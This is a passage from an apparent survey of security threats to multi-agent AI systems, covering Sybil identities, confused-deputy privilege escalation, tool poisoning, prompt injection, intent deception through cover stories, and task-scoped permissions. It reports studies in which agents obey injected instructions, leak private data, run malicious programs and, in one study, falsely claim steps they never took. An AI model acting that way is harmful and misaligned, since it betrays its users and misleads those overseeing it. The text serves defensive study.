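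AgentValve avoids a central operator for each payment, but somebody must also choose the TrustRoots. It therefore still needs an authority at the start, as Douceur's result would suggest.

### Decisions that do not count identities

If each principal had one vote, an owner would gain no votes by adding agents. But the registry must link each agent to its principal, so this rule has the same problems as verification, including rented identities.

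Designers must also decide who counts as a principal. If a travel company runs 300 agents for 300 customers, giving the company one vote leaves out most of its customers' experiences, but giving each customer a vote lets the company invent customers to gain more votes.

The registry could instead require evidence, so that one bank record of a double charge would outweigh 21 unsupported votes. But some evidence is easy to manufacture. The owner's agents can book rooms at the owner's hotel and present real receipts, and the owner pays only the transaction fees because the rest of the money comes back. A record of a double charge is harder to fake, because a competitor can get one only if the hotel really charges twice. Evidence of specific failures should therefore count for more than evidence of satisfied customers.

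For some decisions, a suitable procedure makes extra identities worthless. Suppose a travel site gives away one advertising slot by lottery among 21 hotels. Each has about a 5 percent chance, but a hotel that enters under 21 names has a 51 percent chance. If the site instead sells the slot to the highest bidder for the amount of the second-highest bid, extra names do not help. A hotel that bids 100 euros against a rival's 80 pays 80. If it also bids 90 under another name, it still wins but pays 90.

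*On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (2024) shows that, for a single item, this auction is the only rule that always awards the item, treats bidders alike, rewards honest bids and gives no advantage to extra identities. Some lotteries among high bidders also qualify if extra identities only have to be unprofitable on average, assuming the other bidders behave honestly. An auction can decide who gets the slot, but it can't show whether a hotel overcharges its guests.

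### What access control adds

Ordinary access control may allow every step of a Sybil attack. Suppose a hotel with 100 rooms lets each booking partner hold two rooms for an hour without payment. A competitor with 50 partner agents can hold every room while each agent stays within its permissions. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* lists a similar threat, in which an attacker creates many agents to exhaust a service's storage or bandwidth.

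Access control helps when it withholds a permission entirely. If no new partner may read the guest list, a thousand new partners cannot read it either. But when each identity gets a small allowance, the total grows with the number of identities. If each agent may look up one guest, a thousand agents can look up a thousand guests and combine the results.

The hotel could apply its limit to each principal, so that the competitor's 50 agents could hold only two rooms in total. This requires a record of which agents belong to whom. In SAGA, a security architecture in which users register their agents, a central provider keeps such a record. Without one, the hotel could limit all new partners to ten rooms combined. The competitor could then block only those ten, but honest newcomers might find none left.

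## Privilege escalation: using authority that was never granted

Suppose the traveller lets her assistant read her email but not send any. If a message goes out on the assistant's initiative anyway, the assistant has used authority she never granted, which is privilege escalation. The assistant might have gained new rights, for example by finding a forgotten password or by requesting a broader token that the service issued without checking. Or it might have asked another of her agents, one that is allowed to send email, to send the message. In that case its own rights stay the same, and neither agent needs to lie about who it is.

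This problem is older than AI agents. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app that has no permission to read the phone's location but gets the location through the settings app, which has permission. The paper defines escalation broadly, as any action outside the smallest set that the user's task requires, even if someone granted access for it. So an assistant with access to the whole mailbox escalates if it opens a letter from the traveller's doctor while booking a flight. This definition covers a real harm, since people often grant agents far more access than a task needs. But it also covers harmless extra steps, such as checking the weather in Lisbon, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest set is often unknown in advance. It is easier to check an action against what someone granted, because there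 is usually a record of the grant.

### Hardy's compiler

The standard example of borrowed authority comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) described the incident about eleven years after it happened.

Tymshare's compiler collected statistics in a file in its own directory. The staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory so that it could update the statistics, but the directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file where the compiler should put debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

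The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to the file but never checked whether the user could, so the write went through without anyone forging an identity.

Hardy considers some obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to put debugging output in its own directory, but some users might have a good reason to put it there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, so someone would have to keep a list of them and update it whenever the staff added one. Tymshare then let the compiler specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's. That would have protected the billing file, but other programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some permissions had nothing to do with files.

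Hardy attributes the problem to a compiler that "serves two masters". It got the name of the file from the user and the permission to write from the company, and nothing connected the two. Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. Instead of typing a name, the user hands the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it. The compiler uses a separate capability for its statistics, so it can't confuse the two permissions.

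*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the confused deputy to four conditions: a user lacks a right, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the right as a result. These conditions seem too broad because they also cover behavior that Tymshare wanted. Every time a user ran the compiler, it updated the statistics file, which the user had no right to change. Many services exist to do things that their users may not do themselves. The billing case was different because the company had granted the permission for one purpose and the compiler used it for another.

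### When the deputy is a language model

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it needs the database for administrative work. If the agent answers, the employee gets data they are not authorized to see. Better authentication would not help, because the employee logged in under their own name. The agent should have handled the request with the employee's permissions instead of its own.

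Real agents do let other people use their access this way. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues found that the agents they tested carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, including strangers whom the owners had never mentioned. The agents mainly refused when a request looked harmful. Some of the requests they accepted used up paid computing without benefiting the owner.

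Common software for building agents also separates names from permissions, much as Tymshare's system did. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three sets of tools: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit for payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent may use, such as one for making payments. By default, none checks whether the values the model supplies in a request, such as the account to be paid, are authorised.

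In a LangChain demonstration with a mock payment system, a request to redirect a merchant's income to an unapproved account went through. A check against a fixed list of approved accounts that the model could not change blocked the same request. Mellafe Zuvic scripted the model's output, so the demonstration shows how the software handles a bad request but doesn't measure how often a model makes one. Developers can also add their own checks.

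Estimates of how often models make such requests vary widely. In prompt injection tests summarised by Mellafe Zuvic, twelve cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action 60.3 percent of the time on average and fifteen flagship models 18.9 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports much higher rates for four models, averaging 90.55 percent when they chose each step as they went and 79.05 percent when they planned first. It also finds that more capable models were easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better. Four models are a weak basis for that conclusion, and in the larger comparison the flagship models made fewer attempts than the cheaper ones. Even 18.9 percent is far too high for an agent that can move money without a further check.

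Capabilities would help here, though less than they helped the compiler. The compiler's code determined when it wrote statistics and when it wrote debugging output, so the programmer could also specify which capability it used for each. A language model chooses what to do based on the text it has received, which may include the traveller's request, a hotel's web page and messages from other agents. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Hardy's phrase to this situation, where one master is the person who installed the agent and the other is whatever document or tool description the agent last retrieved.

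Ji and colleagues tested a simulated smart home in which guests could leave messages but only the owner was allowed to have the door opened. When they joined an owner's request and a guest's instruction into one text, the guest could get the door opened, even though the model had been specially trained to resist prompt injection. The agent had permission to open the door, and the model had only the text itself from which to work out which words came from the owner.

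Suppose the traveller's assistant holds one capability for her passport number and another for sending messages. A malicious web page cannot give the assistant a capability for her medical records, so those stay safe. But the page may still cause the assistant to send the passport number to the wrong place, using two capabilities the assistant properly holds. The claim by Surapani and colleagues that the confused deputy cannot arise under a strict capability system is therefore right about authority the agent does not hold, but too strong for an agent that holds several capabilities at once. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) similarly distinguishes a single call, where capabilities solve the problem, from a program that works in many steps and may hold several unrelated authorities at the same time.

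It would be safer to have one agent with no valuable capabilities read web pages and another make the bookings. But the reading agent still has to report to the booking agent, so it may pass on instructions from a page.

### Misleading tool descriptions

The model reads a tool's description before deciding whether to use the tool, so whoever writes the description can influence the agent before any tool runs. Wang and colleagues call hiding instructions in the description "tool poisoning", and their example of privilege escalation uses it.

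A tool can obtain information from restricted files without having access to them if its description misleads an agent that has access. For example, a currency converter's description might claim that it needs private information unrelated to exchange rates. An agent that believes this uses its own permission to fetch the information, then sends it to the converter. Checking each step separately does not reveal the problem, since the agent is allowed to read the file and to use the converter.

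A tool's description can also mislead without giving any instructions. If a tool is described as checking whether a room is free but actually books it, an assistant with permission to book will reserve the room for the traveller when it was only trying to check availability. A filter that searches for suspicious instructions would miss this because the description contains none.

Ji and colleagues exclude misleading tool descriptions from their list of attacks because they assume tools come from a trusted supplier. This assumption is reasonable for a company that writes its own tools, but not for an assistant that connects to servers run by strangers. When anyone can supply tools, the harness should decide what data a tool may receive without relying on what the tool's provider says it needs.

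### Whether models obey other agents

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would run a malicious program more readily when another agent asks than when a person does. The 18 models tested had version dates from November 2024 to July 2025, so the results are for models well behind today's.

In one setting, a person asked an agent with command-line access to run the program, and 17 of the 18 models did. In another, a person asked an innocent question and the agent found the malicious instruction in a document, which 15 models followed. In the last, the agent that read the document had no command-line access and had to ask a second agent that did. All 18 models ran the program. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 had each refused the instruction in the document, but complied when another agent passed it on.

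These figures give the percentage of models that were vulnerable. The researchers tried six prompts up to three times each and called a model vulnerable if it ran the program even once, so 100 percent means that every model failed at least once. However, the most effective single prompt did succeed with every model through a second agent, and with 77.8 percent of models through a document.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people, but their experiment does not quite establish this, because more changed than who sent the command. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions. It also received the command without the text that, in the other settings, pressed the model to obey and might have aroused suspicion. A person who sent the same bare command to an agent with the same job might have been just as successful.

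The choice of tool also mattered. When the test was repeated on three models with a tool meant only for checking a network connection, none of the second agents ran the malicious command, because each took only the address it needed from the message. The same models still failed when the command came directly from a person or a document. With a more flexible tool, the attack through a second agent worked again on all three. A tool that is narrow enough can therefore block an attack that the model does not recognise.

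El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, isolated the effect of the other party's identity more carefully. They gave four models private records, a privacy policy and a request for information, and changed only the sentence that described who would receive the answer and the format of the reply. The table shows how often the models leaked private data, in percent. JSON is a structured format that software commonly uses to exchange data.

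| Model | To an agent, in plain text | To a person, in plain text | To an agent, in JSON | To a person, in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.4 | 89.2 | 90.5 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o | 95.5 | 82.9 | 90.5 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.0 | 68.0 | 59.9 | 69.4 |
| Mistral Large | 96.5 | 94.0 | 92.5 | 90.0 |
| Average | 94.8 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 82.6 |

The rates are high because many of the requests were adversarial. With ordinary requests, the models leaked data 12 percent of the time. In plain text, all four models leaked more to an agent. In JSON, the average hardly changed, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet still leaked more to an agent and Llama 3.3 leaked less.

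In a further test, GPT-4o leaked an average of 4.2 pieces of data to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human engineer and 5.0 to an agent. The difference between the engineer and the agent was too small to be reliable, so a technical setting may matter more than whether the recipient is an agent. Llama 3.3 showed no reliable effect in a similar controlled test.

A newer study, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite tendency. It sent 696 requests to 24 models in two versions, one from a person and one from a user who claimed to be an AI agent. Most of the requests were for help in gaining power or taking it from others, such as winning a licence that a competitor holds. For these, the odds of a refusal were about twice as high when the user claimed to be an agent, compared with 1.4 times as high for other requests that models tend to refuse. The gap on requests about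 power was larger for more capable models.

These results can all be true. In *PowerBench*, the agent usually seeks something for itself, and models seem to respond cautiously to that. In the experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues, the agent passes on what looks like a routine instruction within a shared job. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that lower-status agents complied more often with unsafe requests, which supports an explanation based on roles. Reid and colleagues add that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them. *PowerBench* also tested only single messages, without tools and with the models' reasoning turned off, so its results may not apply to agents carrying out tasks.

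Relying on this wariness for security would be unwise in any case because, as Martorell and colleagues point out, agents have a reason to pose as people when models refuse agents more often than they refuse people.

### A flaw in ServiceNow's AI platform

In October 2025, the security firm AppOmni found a flaw in the AI platform of ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle internal requests such as IT support. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, someone who had not logged in could impersonate another user and do anything that user was entitled to do. The flaw affected Now Assist AI Agents and the Virtual Agent API. ServiceNow rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

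ServiceNow installed a security update on most of the systems it hosts on 30 October, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that it also shared the update with partners and with customers who run the software themselves. The company disclosed the flaw on 12 January 2026. It told customers which versions contain the fix, but the available reports do not describe what the update changed. CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix.

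Here the attacker, who had no rights, would have gained those of the chosen user through a false identity. A reliable login check would have prevented that, but not the salary request, because the employee's identity was real.

### Rights that can only shrink

Surapani and colleagues describe how a limit on an agent's permission can be lost when it passes a request to another agent. A user lets an orchestrator read an inbox to summarise invoices. One message contains text asking for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that it had permission only to read. The finance agent presents a valid credential, and the bank makes the payment.

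The usual remedy is a rule that rights may only shrink when one party passes them to another. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) traces this rule to the theory of capabilities, in which a holder can create a weaker capability for someone else but never a stronger one. One way to implement the rule is with a macaroon, a credential that a holder can restrict further but nobody can loosen. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists what each permission should specify: the resource, the permitted operation, limits on values, an expiry time, whether the holder may pass it on, and any approval it needs.

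The traveller's booking could involve three such steps: from her to the assistant, then to the hotel's agent, and then to a payment agent.

| Holder | May pay for | Spending limit | Passport number | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Anything | 5,000 euros | May share it with anyone | No set time |
| Assistant | A flight and a hotel for this trip | 1,200 euros | May share it with the airline and the hotel | One week |
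| Hotel's agent | Three nights at this hotel | 500 euros | May use it for check-in | One day |
| Payment agent | One charge for this booking | 450 euros | No access | Ten minutes |

If R₀ is the set of rights the traveller holds and R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the sets that the three agents receive, the rule requires R₃ ⊆ R₂ ⊆ R₁ ⊆ R₀, meaning that each set is contained in the one before it. Suppose a prompt injection leads the hotel's agent to grant the payment agent 800 euros instead of 450. A bank that enforces the rule applies the lowest limit in the chain, which is 500 euros, so the payment agent cannot spend the other 300. To do this, the bank needs reliable evidence of every step in the chain, which is harder to get when different companies run the agents.

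The rule also has to cover rights an agent gets from elsewhere. The payment agent may work for the hotel and have permission to issue refunds from the hotel's account. If a message in the traveller's chain leads it to refund her 2,000 euros, no one has passed on too much authority, because the right to issue refunds never came from her. *Beyond Proof of Possession* therefore treats any use of a right outside the original request's authority as invalid, even if the agent holds that right independently.

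Taken literally, though, this would block ordinary work. The traveller has no right to edit the hotel's reservation system, but the hotel's agent must edit it to record her booking. Like the compiler with its statistics file, the agent needs to use the hotel's authority for the hotel's records and the traveller's authority for her money. The software has to track which authority applies to each action, and it cannot leave that to a model that a message might mislead.

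Even a correctly enforced chain does not limit what agents can do together. The assistant still has to divide the 1,200 euros between the booking agents, and information is harder to divide. Surapani and colleagues note that an assistant with separate permissions to read a calendar, locations, emails and contacts can combine them to infer relationships that no single source reveals. Two agents could do the same by pooling what each is allowed to see.

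An agent can also keep rights it no longer needs. The hotel's agent may finish the booking in five minutes and keep its permission for the rest of the day. Reid and colleagues warn of "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after someone has shut down the agent that supervised them. They argue that a change in permissions should interrupt work in progress, because a check at the start of a task cannot detect a later change.

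Finally, an agent can misuse rights it properly has. The hotel's agent could stay within its limit and still book a 450-euro room when a 300-euro room would have suited the traveller just as well. Rules that permit only what the current task needs could prevent some of this misuse, but not all. For instance, the hotel needs the traveller's passport number for check-in, and the operator of its agent could sell the number without any further rights from the chain.

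## Intent deception: a false account of what access is for

The hotel's agent asks the traveller's assistant for her passport number, gives check-in as the reason, and receives the number. If the hotel was already planning to sell the number, this is intent deception, because the hotel obtained access by stating a purpose that was false at the time.

Each part of this definition rules something out. If the assistant would have sent the number to anyone who asked, the stated purpose made no difference, and the traveller's problem is a careless assistant. If the agent took the number from a file it had no right to open, that is privilege escalation. If the hotel wanted the number only for check-in when it asked, and decided a month later to sell it, it broke a promise but did not lie to get the number. An agent that hides that it is an agent is also lying, but about what it is rather than why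 it wants access.

An attempt can be deceptive even if it fails. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) studies a broader category than intent deception, in which someone deliberately misleads an AI agent so that it departs from what its user authorised. The paper classifies an attempt by its aim and its misleading content, whatever the result. This is useful for record-keeping because a service that logs only successful lies will have no record of those who repeatedly try and fail.

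### Whose purpose counts

One request can have several purposes. The hotel may want the passport number only for check-in, while the software company that operates the hotel's agent keeps a copy to sell. The traveller cares about what happens to her number, so the purposes of everyone who can decide that are relevant. The operator's plan to sell the number makes the statement "for check-in" false, even though the hotel believes it.

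The model's goal matters when the model decides how the access will be used. Suppose the hotel instructs its agent to sell more room upgrades. The model requests access to the traveller's calendar "to confirm her arrival time", but plans to look for a birthday or an anniversary that would help sell an upgrade. Nobody at the hotel chose that lie, but it still fits the definition, which depends on the statement and the planned use rather than on who is to blame.

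### Four borderline cases

Suppose the hotel's agent receives the passport number for check-in, and an hour later a prompt injection leads it to send the number to a stranger. The hotel told the truth when it asked, so it did not deceive the assistant. *AI Identity* calls this kind of hijacking "puppeteering" and points out that the agent's credentials stay valid throughout. The remedy is to protect the agent against injections and cut off its access when someone notices the hijacking. But if the stranger then uses the agent to ask for the traveller's card number "to hold the room", that request is deceptive.

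An agent's task may also change after it gains access. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that monitors the environment using harmless sensor data and later moves to confidential mapping or surveillance. They would verify its identity again before granting the new permissions it needs. Presumably it should also lose the old ones. The change involves deception only if the operator planned it from the start, or later renews the old access by claiming that the monitoring continues.

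A hotel that needs the number for check-in and also plans to sell it has stated a true purpose and hidden another. This is normally deception, because "for check-in" implies "only for check-in", and the assistant relied on that. But some hidden purposes don't matter, such as counting how many guests come from each country, since few travellers would withhold the number because of that. A reasonable test is whether the assistant would have refused if it had known. Services can make such cases clearer by requiring the requester to state that it has no other use in mind, so that concealing one means lying rather than just leaving it out.

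In the last case, a marketing company wants hotel guests' ages for advertising but tells its agent that they are for a public-health study, and the agent repeats this to the hotel. The company has committed intent deception through its agent. Better checks on the agent would not reveal the deception, because the agent's instructions, records and reasoning all match the story. The hotel needs a statement of purpose from the company itself and a way to hold the company to it.

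### The government agent and the robot teammate

The government example in the survey by Wang and colleagues is hypothetical, and it may not be a case of intent deception. A foreign agent starts by sending a government agent ordinary data queries, then gradually turns to classified information. The operator gained access by deception if they intended this from the beginning, but if they became curious only after a month of honest work, they obtained access honestly and misused it later.

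The government agent receives the same messages either way. Boots would record such a case as indeterminate unless other evidence established the operator's purpose. That purpose matters when deciding whether to punish the operator, but much less when deciding whether to answer the next question. In both versions, the government needs to keep checking after login.

In the study by Hao and colleagues that the survey cites, the robot that poses as a teammate watches the others to predict where congestion will occur. A neural network makes these predictions from the robot's observations, and the robot plans paths that save its own resources without attracting attention. The other robots tolerate its presence because they treat it as a teammate, so the false purpose is only implied.

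It is also unclear whether the robot joined under false pretences. The study's abstract, quoted in Robotics & Machine Learning Daily News' *Studies from Nanjing University Further Understanding of Robotics and Automation* (2024), refers to infiltration that turns agents malicious, which sounds more like a hijacking after admission. The study is about movement planning, so it provides little evidence on whether a cover story can persuade a language model.

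### Experiments with cover stories

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested cover stories in conversations between two agents. A user's assistant, with access to the user's emails, medical history, financial documents and calendar, planned a trip, a home purchase or an insurance package with an outside company's agent. The outside agent offered suitable options but also asked for private information, each time with a reason that fitted the task. In one example, it asked about a home buyer's retirement plans, supposedly to find homes suited to an active life.

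The benchmark contains 611 attacks of this kind, spread over twelve fictional users. Another 253 attacks were designed to make the assistant act against the user's wishes, for instance by cancelling a medical appointment to make house hunting less stressful. GPT-5 judged the results by checking what the assistants said and did against a prepared list of private details and forbidden actions. The table shows the results for travel, in percent.

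| Model | Private data leaked | Unwanted action taken | Trip plan completed during privacy attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5 | 55.3 | 96.6 |
| Grok 3 | 68.0 | 42.9 | 99.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2 | 32.6 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8 | 4.3 | 95.2 |
| o3-mini | 53.4 | 17.7 | 75.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5 | 2.2 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6 | 18.9 | 83.1 |

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that models that plan better also leak more. The table broadly supports this, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed almost as much of the plan as GPT-5 and leaked far less often, so good planning does not seem to require as much leaking as GPT-5 showed. Claude Haiku 3.5 may have leaked little partly because it left a third of the plan unfinished.

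A stated reason for access probably works better when it suits the information requested. Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed health information in 96 percent of attempts by an insurance agent but in only 50 percent of attempts by a real-estate agent. The second figure has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true gap could be much smaller. Information unrelated to the task also leaked in 58 percent of the insurance attempts and 72 percent of the real-estate attempts.

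Many of these answers would have been mistakes even if the outside agent had been honest. When the agent asked about guest rooms, the assistant should have said that the family needs space for visitors, without adding that one partner's parents come every month from Vancouver. An assistant that shares only what the stated purpose requires will reveal less to a dishonest agent, and it does not have to work out which agents are lying.

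The assistants had no way to check the outside agent's claims, and all seven models date from 2025 or earlier. Every attack included a reason, so the experiment does not show how many would have worked without one.

Boots measured the effect of giving a reason more directly. One agent agreed to help check a briefing, and another later asked it to release the briefing to outsiders, which the user had not authorised. In one version, the second agent added that the first had already agreed to help and should follow through. With that addition, the first agent attempted an unauthorised action in 96.7 percent of runs, up from 43.3 percent.

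The earlier agreement was real and appeared in both versions, and the added sentence gave no new permission. The first agent still judged the evidence in the briefing correctly, so it failed only in what it tried to do. A permission check outside the model could have blocked the release in either version. The lie was about how far an agreement went, not what access was for, but it shows how much difference an empty justification can make. All 1,260 runs in the study used Qwen3-4B, a very small model, so leading models might do much better.

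Newer and larger models still have trouble when the attacker also lies about who it is. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 pose as someone trustworthy and ask a user's agent for money or sensitive information, giving an invented reason such as a deposit for surgery. The agent could make payments through simulated apps. In 160 Chinese tasks, the attack succeeded 16.9 percent of the time against GPT-6, 35.0 percent against Claude Opus 4.6 and 84.3 percent against the small model Qwen3-8B. In 160 English tasks, on which GPT-6 was not tested, success rates ranged from 38.8 to 94.4 percent.

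The agents could often have checked the story, for example by calling a relative. Every model checked less than 32 percent of what it could have, and the models that checked more were not always safer. In the Chinese tasks, DeepSeek-V4 had the highest rate, 31.6 percent, but the attack still succeeded 75.0 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 checked only 9.5 percent and lost money or credentials in 18.1 percent of tasks. In a quarter of the tasks, the attacker's accomplices controlled the means of checking and confirmed the lie. Some agents also claimed to have taken steps they had not, such as calling the police, so a principal cannot rely on an agent's own account of how it handled a suspicious request.

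Adding a safety instruction reduced the attacker's success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1 to 0.6 percent. But when the attacker also used prompt injection, the rate was 45.0 percent despite the instruction. The study does not separate the effects of the false identity and the false purpose. A reliable identity check would have exposed someone posing as a relative, but it would not have stopped a real relative from inventing the surgery.

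Some models resist other kinds of lies well. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had customers' agents buy from restaurants and contractors in a simulated market. Some sellers advertised fake awards, invented reviews or false warnings about competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics, while GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable. The sellers lied about themselves and their competitors, not about why they wanted access. An agent choosing a restaurant can ignore an award and compare menus and prices, but an agent asked a plausible question in the middle of a job has no similar comparison to make. This may be why cover stories work so well, though the two experiments differ too much to confirm it.

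### Why an identity credential cannot certify intent

*AI Identity* argues that demanding better credentials cannot solve intent deception, and calls it a "category error" to infer from correct cryptography that an agent is acting properly.

The issuer of any signed evidence can vouch only for what it was able to check. *AI Identity* reviews the current methods and concludes that they all authenticate the "container", such as a token or a certificate. They do not establish what the agent inside will do next.

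The next premise is that everything a credential confirms can be true whether the agent's purpose is good or bad. In the paper's example, an agent corrupted by a prompt injection copies sensitive data out of a database. Protected hardware correctly confirms that nobody has altered the agent's program, and a zero-knowledge proof correctly confirms that the agent had permission to open the database, but neither reveals the theft. This agent was hijacked, but the premise is even stronger when an operator lies from the start, because then nothing has gone wrong inside the agent for a better check to find.

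Finally, the argument holds only if no additional evidence would rule out a bad purpose. *AI Identity* examines two possible sources of such evidence. The first is behavioural contracts, which are rules that software enforces on an agent's actions, but an agent can obey every rule while pursuing a different goal. The second, SVIP, uses a model's internal state to confirm which model produced an answer, but it cannot show whether someone has manipulated the model's reasoning.

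The first two premises seem right, but the last is too strong for some simple uses of data. Suppose the hotel checks passport numbers with a short, fixed program in protected hardware, which compares each number with the booking and then deletes it. Proof that only this program received the number would also show what the hotel used it for. This approach fails for an agent built on a language model, because its actions depend on whatever text it reads next. It also fails once staff can see the number. *AI Identity* leaves open whether anyone could ever prove intent cryptographically.

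Some databases already attach permitted purposes to data and compare them with the purpose each user declares. This stops honest users from using data for other purposes, but a dishonest user can falsely declare a permitted one. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a short-lived certificate that ties an agent's actions to the user's current request. It describes the certificate as evidence for a decision about one limited action, not as proof of how anyone will use the data afterwards.

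### When a signed purpose deters lying

A signed statement of purpose can be useful even though it does not prove the purpose. As with a signed Agent Card, the hotel will find it hard to deny the statement later, so others can punish it for lying. They can also compare the statement with what the hotel does. *AI Identity* proposes a similar comparison for agents, with confidence in an agent falling as its behaviour departs from what it declared.

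A penalty deters a party that weighs expected gains and losses if pF > G, where G is the gain from lying, p is the chance that someone discovers and proves the lie, and F is the penalty. Suppose the hotel can sell 1,000 passport numbers for 10 euros each. If it has a 50 percent chance of being caught, any penalty above 20,000 euros makes the lie unprofitable. If the chance is 1 percent, the penalty must exceed a million euros, which may be more than the hotel could pay.

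The chance of being caught is often low because the misuse happens out of sight. The traveller gives the same passport number to every hotel, so if she finds it for sale, she cannot tell which hotel sold it. An email address that she gave to only one hotel would identify the source.

Even when the source is known, it is hard to prove that the hotel's stated purpose was false at the time. The hotel can say that it decided only later to sell the number. A promise about use is therefore better than a statement of intent. If the hotel signs a promise never to sell the number, any sale breaks it, whatever the hotel first intended. The hotel could also accept responsibility for anything its agent does with the number, even if the agent is hijacked. The wording must be specific, since a purpose such as "to improve our services" allows almost any use.

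The signature must also come from a party with something to lose. An agent has no money or legal standing of its own, so the marketing company itself should sign the public-health story. *AI Identity* (April 2026) reported that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. A company that lies in its own name may still face ordinary claims for fraud or breach of contract, unless it is a shell company that its owners can abandon.

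Someone must then be able to impose the penalty. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems governed by one organisation, systems where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can discipline a department whose agent lied to another department, and a marketplace can expel a dishonest hotel. In an open environment, the traveller might have to sue a foreign company over one passport number, which few people would do.

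A foreign intelligence service that sends an agent to question a government agent may consider one secret worth any penalty the government could impose. It would probably sign whatever statement the government required, through a company it was willing to lose. Against such an opponent, the government has to limit the damage by restricting access.

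## Task-aware access control: permission for one task only

Task-aware access control gives each agent permission for a single task. The permission covers only the actions and resources the task needs, and it expires when the task ends. This lets an organisation limit the damage from a dishonest agent without detecting that it is lying.

Role-based permissions are broader and last longer than task-based ones. If a hotel makes an outside agent a "booking partner", the agent can reserve rooms at any hour, whether or not it has a customer. With permission for one task only, the traveller's assistant could reserve one room for her three nights, and someone who hijacked it a week later would gain no access to the hotel's system. Surapani and colleagues consider roles too coarse for decisions about individual requests. A "support assistant", for example, should have permissions that depend on the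 customer, the state of the complaint and the sensitivity of the data.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, compared departmental and task limits on 100 office tasks in an invented company. The company has fifteen permissions, such as reading a database or emailing outsiders, each worth one to three points depending on its risk, for a total of 31. Limiting an agent to its department's permissions removes 27.9 percent of the points on average, and limiting it to the task as well raises that to 84.4 percent. These figures include the removal of permissions that a task needs, and in 23 of the 100 tasks the agent lacked at least one of those. But the departmental limit leaves an agent with about 22 points and the task limit about 5, so a typical task needs only a small part of what a role permits.

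### Signatures that run out

The idea of tying permissions to tasks is much older than language models. *Towards a task-based paradigm for flexible and adaptable access control* (Thomas and Sandhu, 1993) proposed building access rules around tasks instead of individual subjects and objects. *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)* (Thomas and Sandhu, 1997) set out a family of models. It objected that in ordinary systems, anyone who holds a permission can use it any number of times, and that permissions often stay on long after the work is over. To switch each one off at the right moment, an administrator would have to track the progress of every task.

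Their model copies the way signatures work on paper forms. Any sales clerk may sign a sales order. When one clerk, Tom, signs order 1208, his signature allows certain further actions for a limited time. In the model, an approval switches on a set of permissions for one step of one task. Each permission can be used a set number of times before it switches off. Putting an approval on hold suspends its permissions without cancelling them.

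In Thomas and Sandhu's model, a permission specifies a usage count and the step it belongs to, as well as the usual subject, object and action. A permission to ship the goods for order 1208 therefore cannot be used for order 1209.

They published an untested design and were still building a prototype. Their examples were office procedures with steps known in advance, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Noyan argues that agents are the first users for whom task limits are practical, since their tasks arrive as text that software can read. But workflow software of the 1990s could also track which step it had reached, so agents are hardly the first. Agents do extend task limits to work that nobody has laid out in steps.

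### A policy as a set of pairs

Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, give a simpler formal version for agents. For a task t, the policy is

Π = {(s, x) : s ∈ tools(t), x ∈ operations(t, s)}

where tools(t) is the set of tools or resources that the task needs, and operations(t, s) is the set of things the agent needs to do with each one. The policy takes effect when the task starts and is valid only while the task lasts. The traveller's assistant might receive three pairs: (calendar, read), (hotel system, reserve) and (payment service, charge). It could not edit her calendar or cancel someone's reservation, because the set contains no pair for either.

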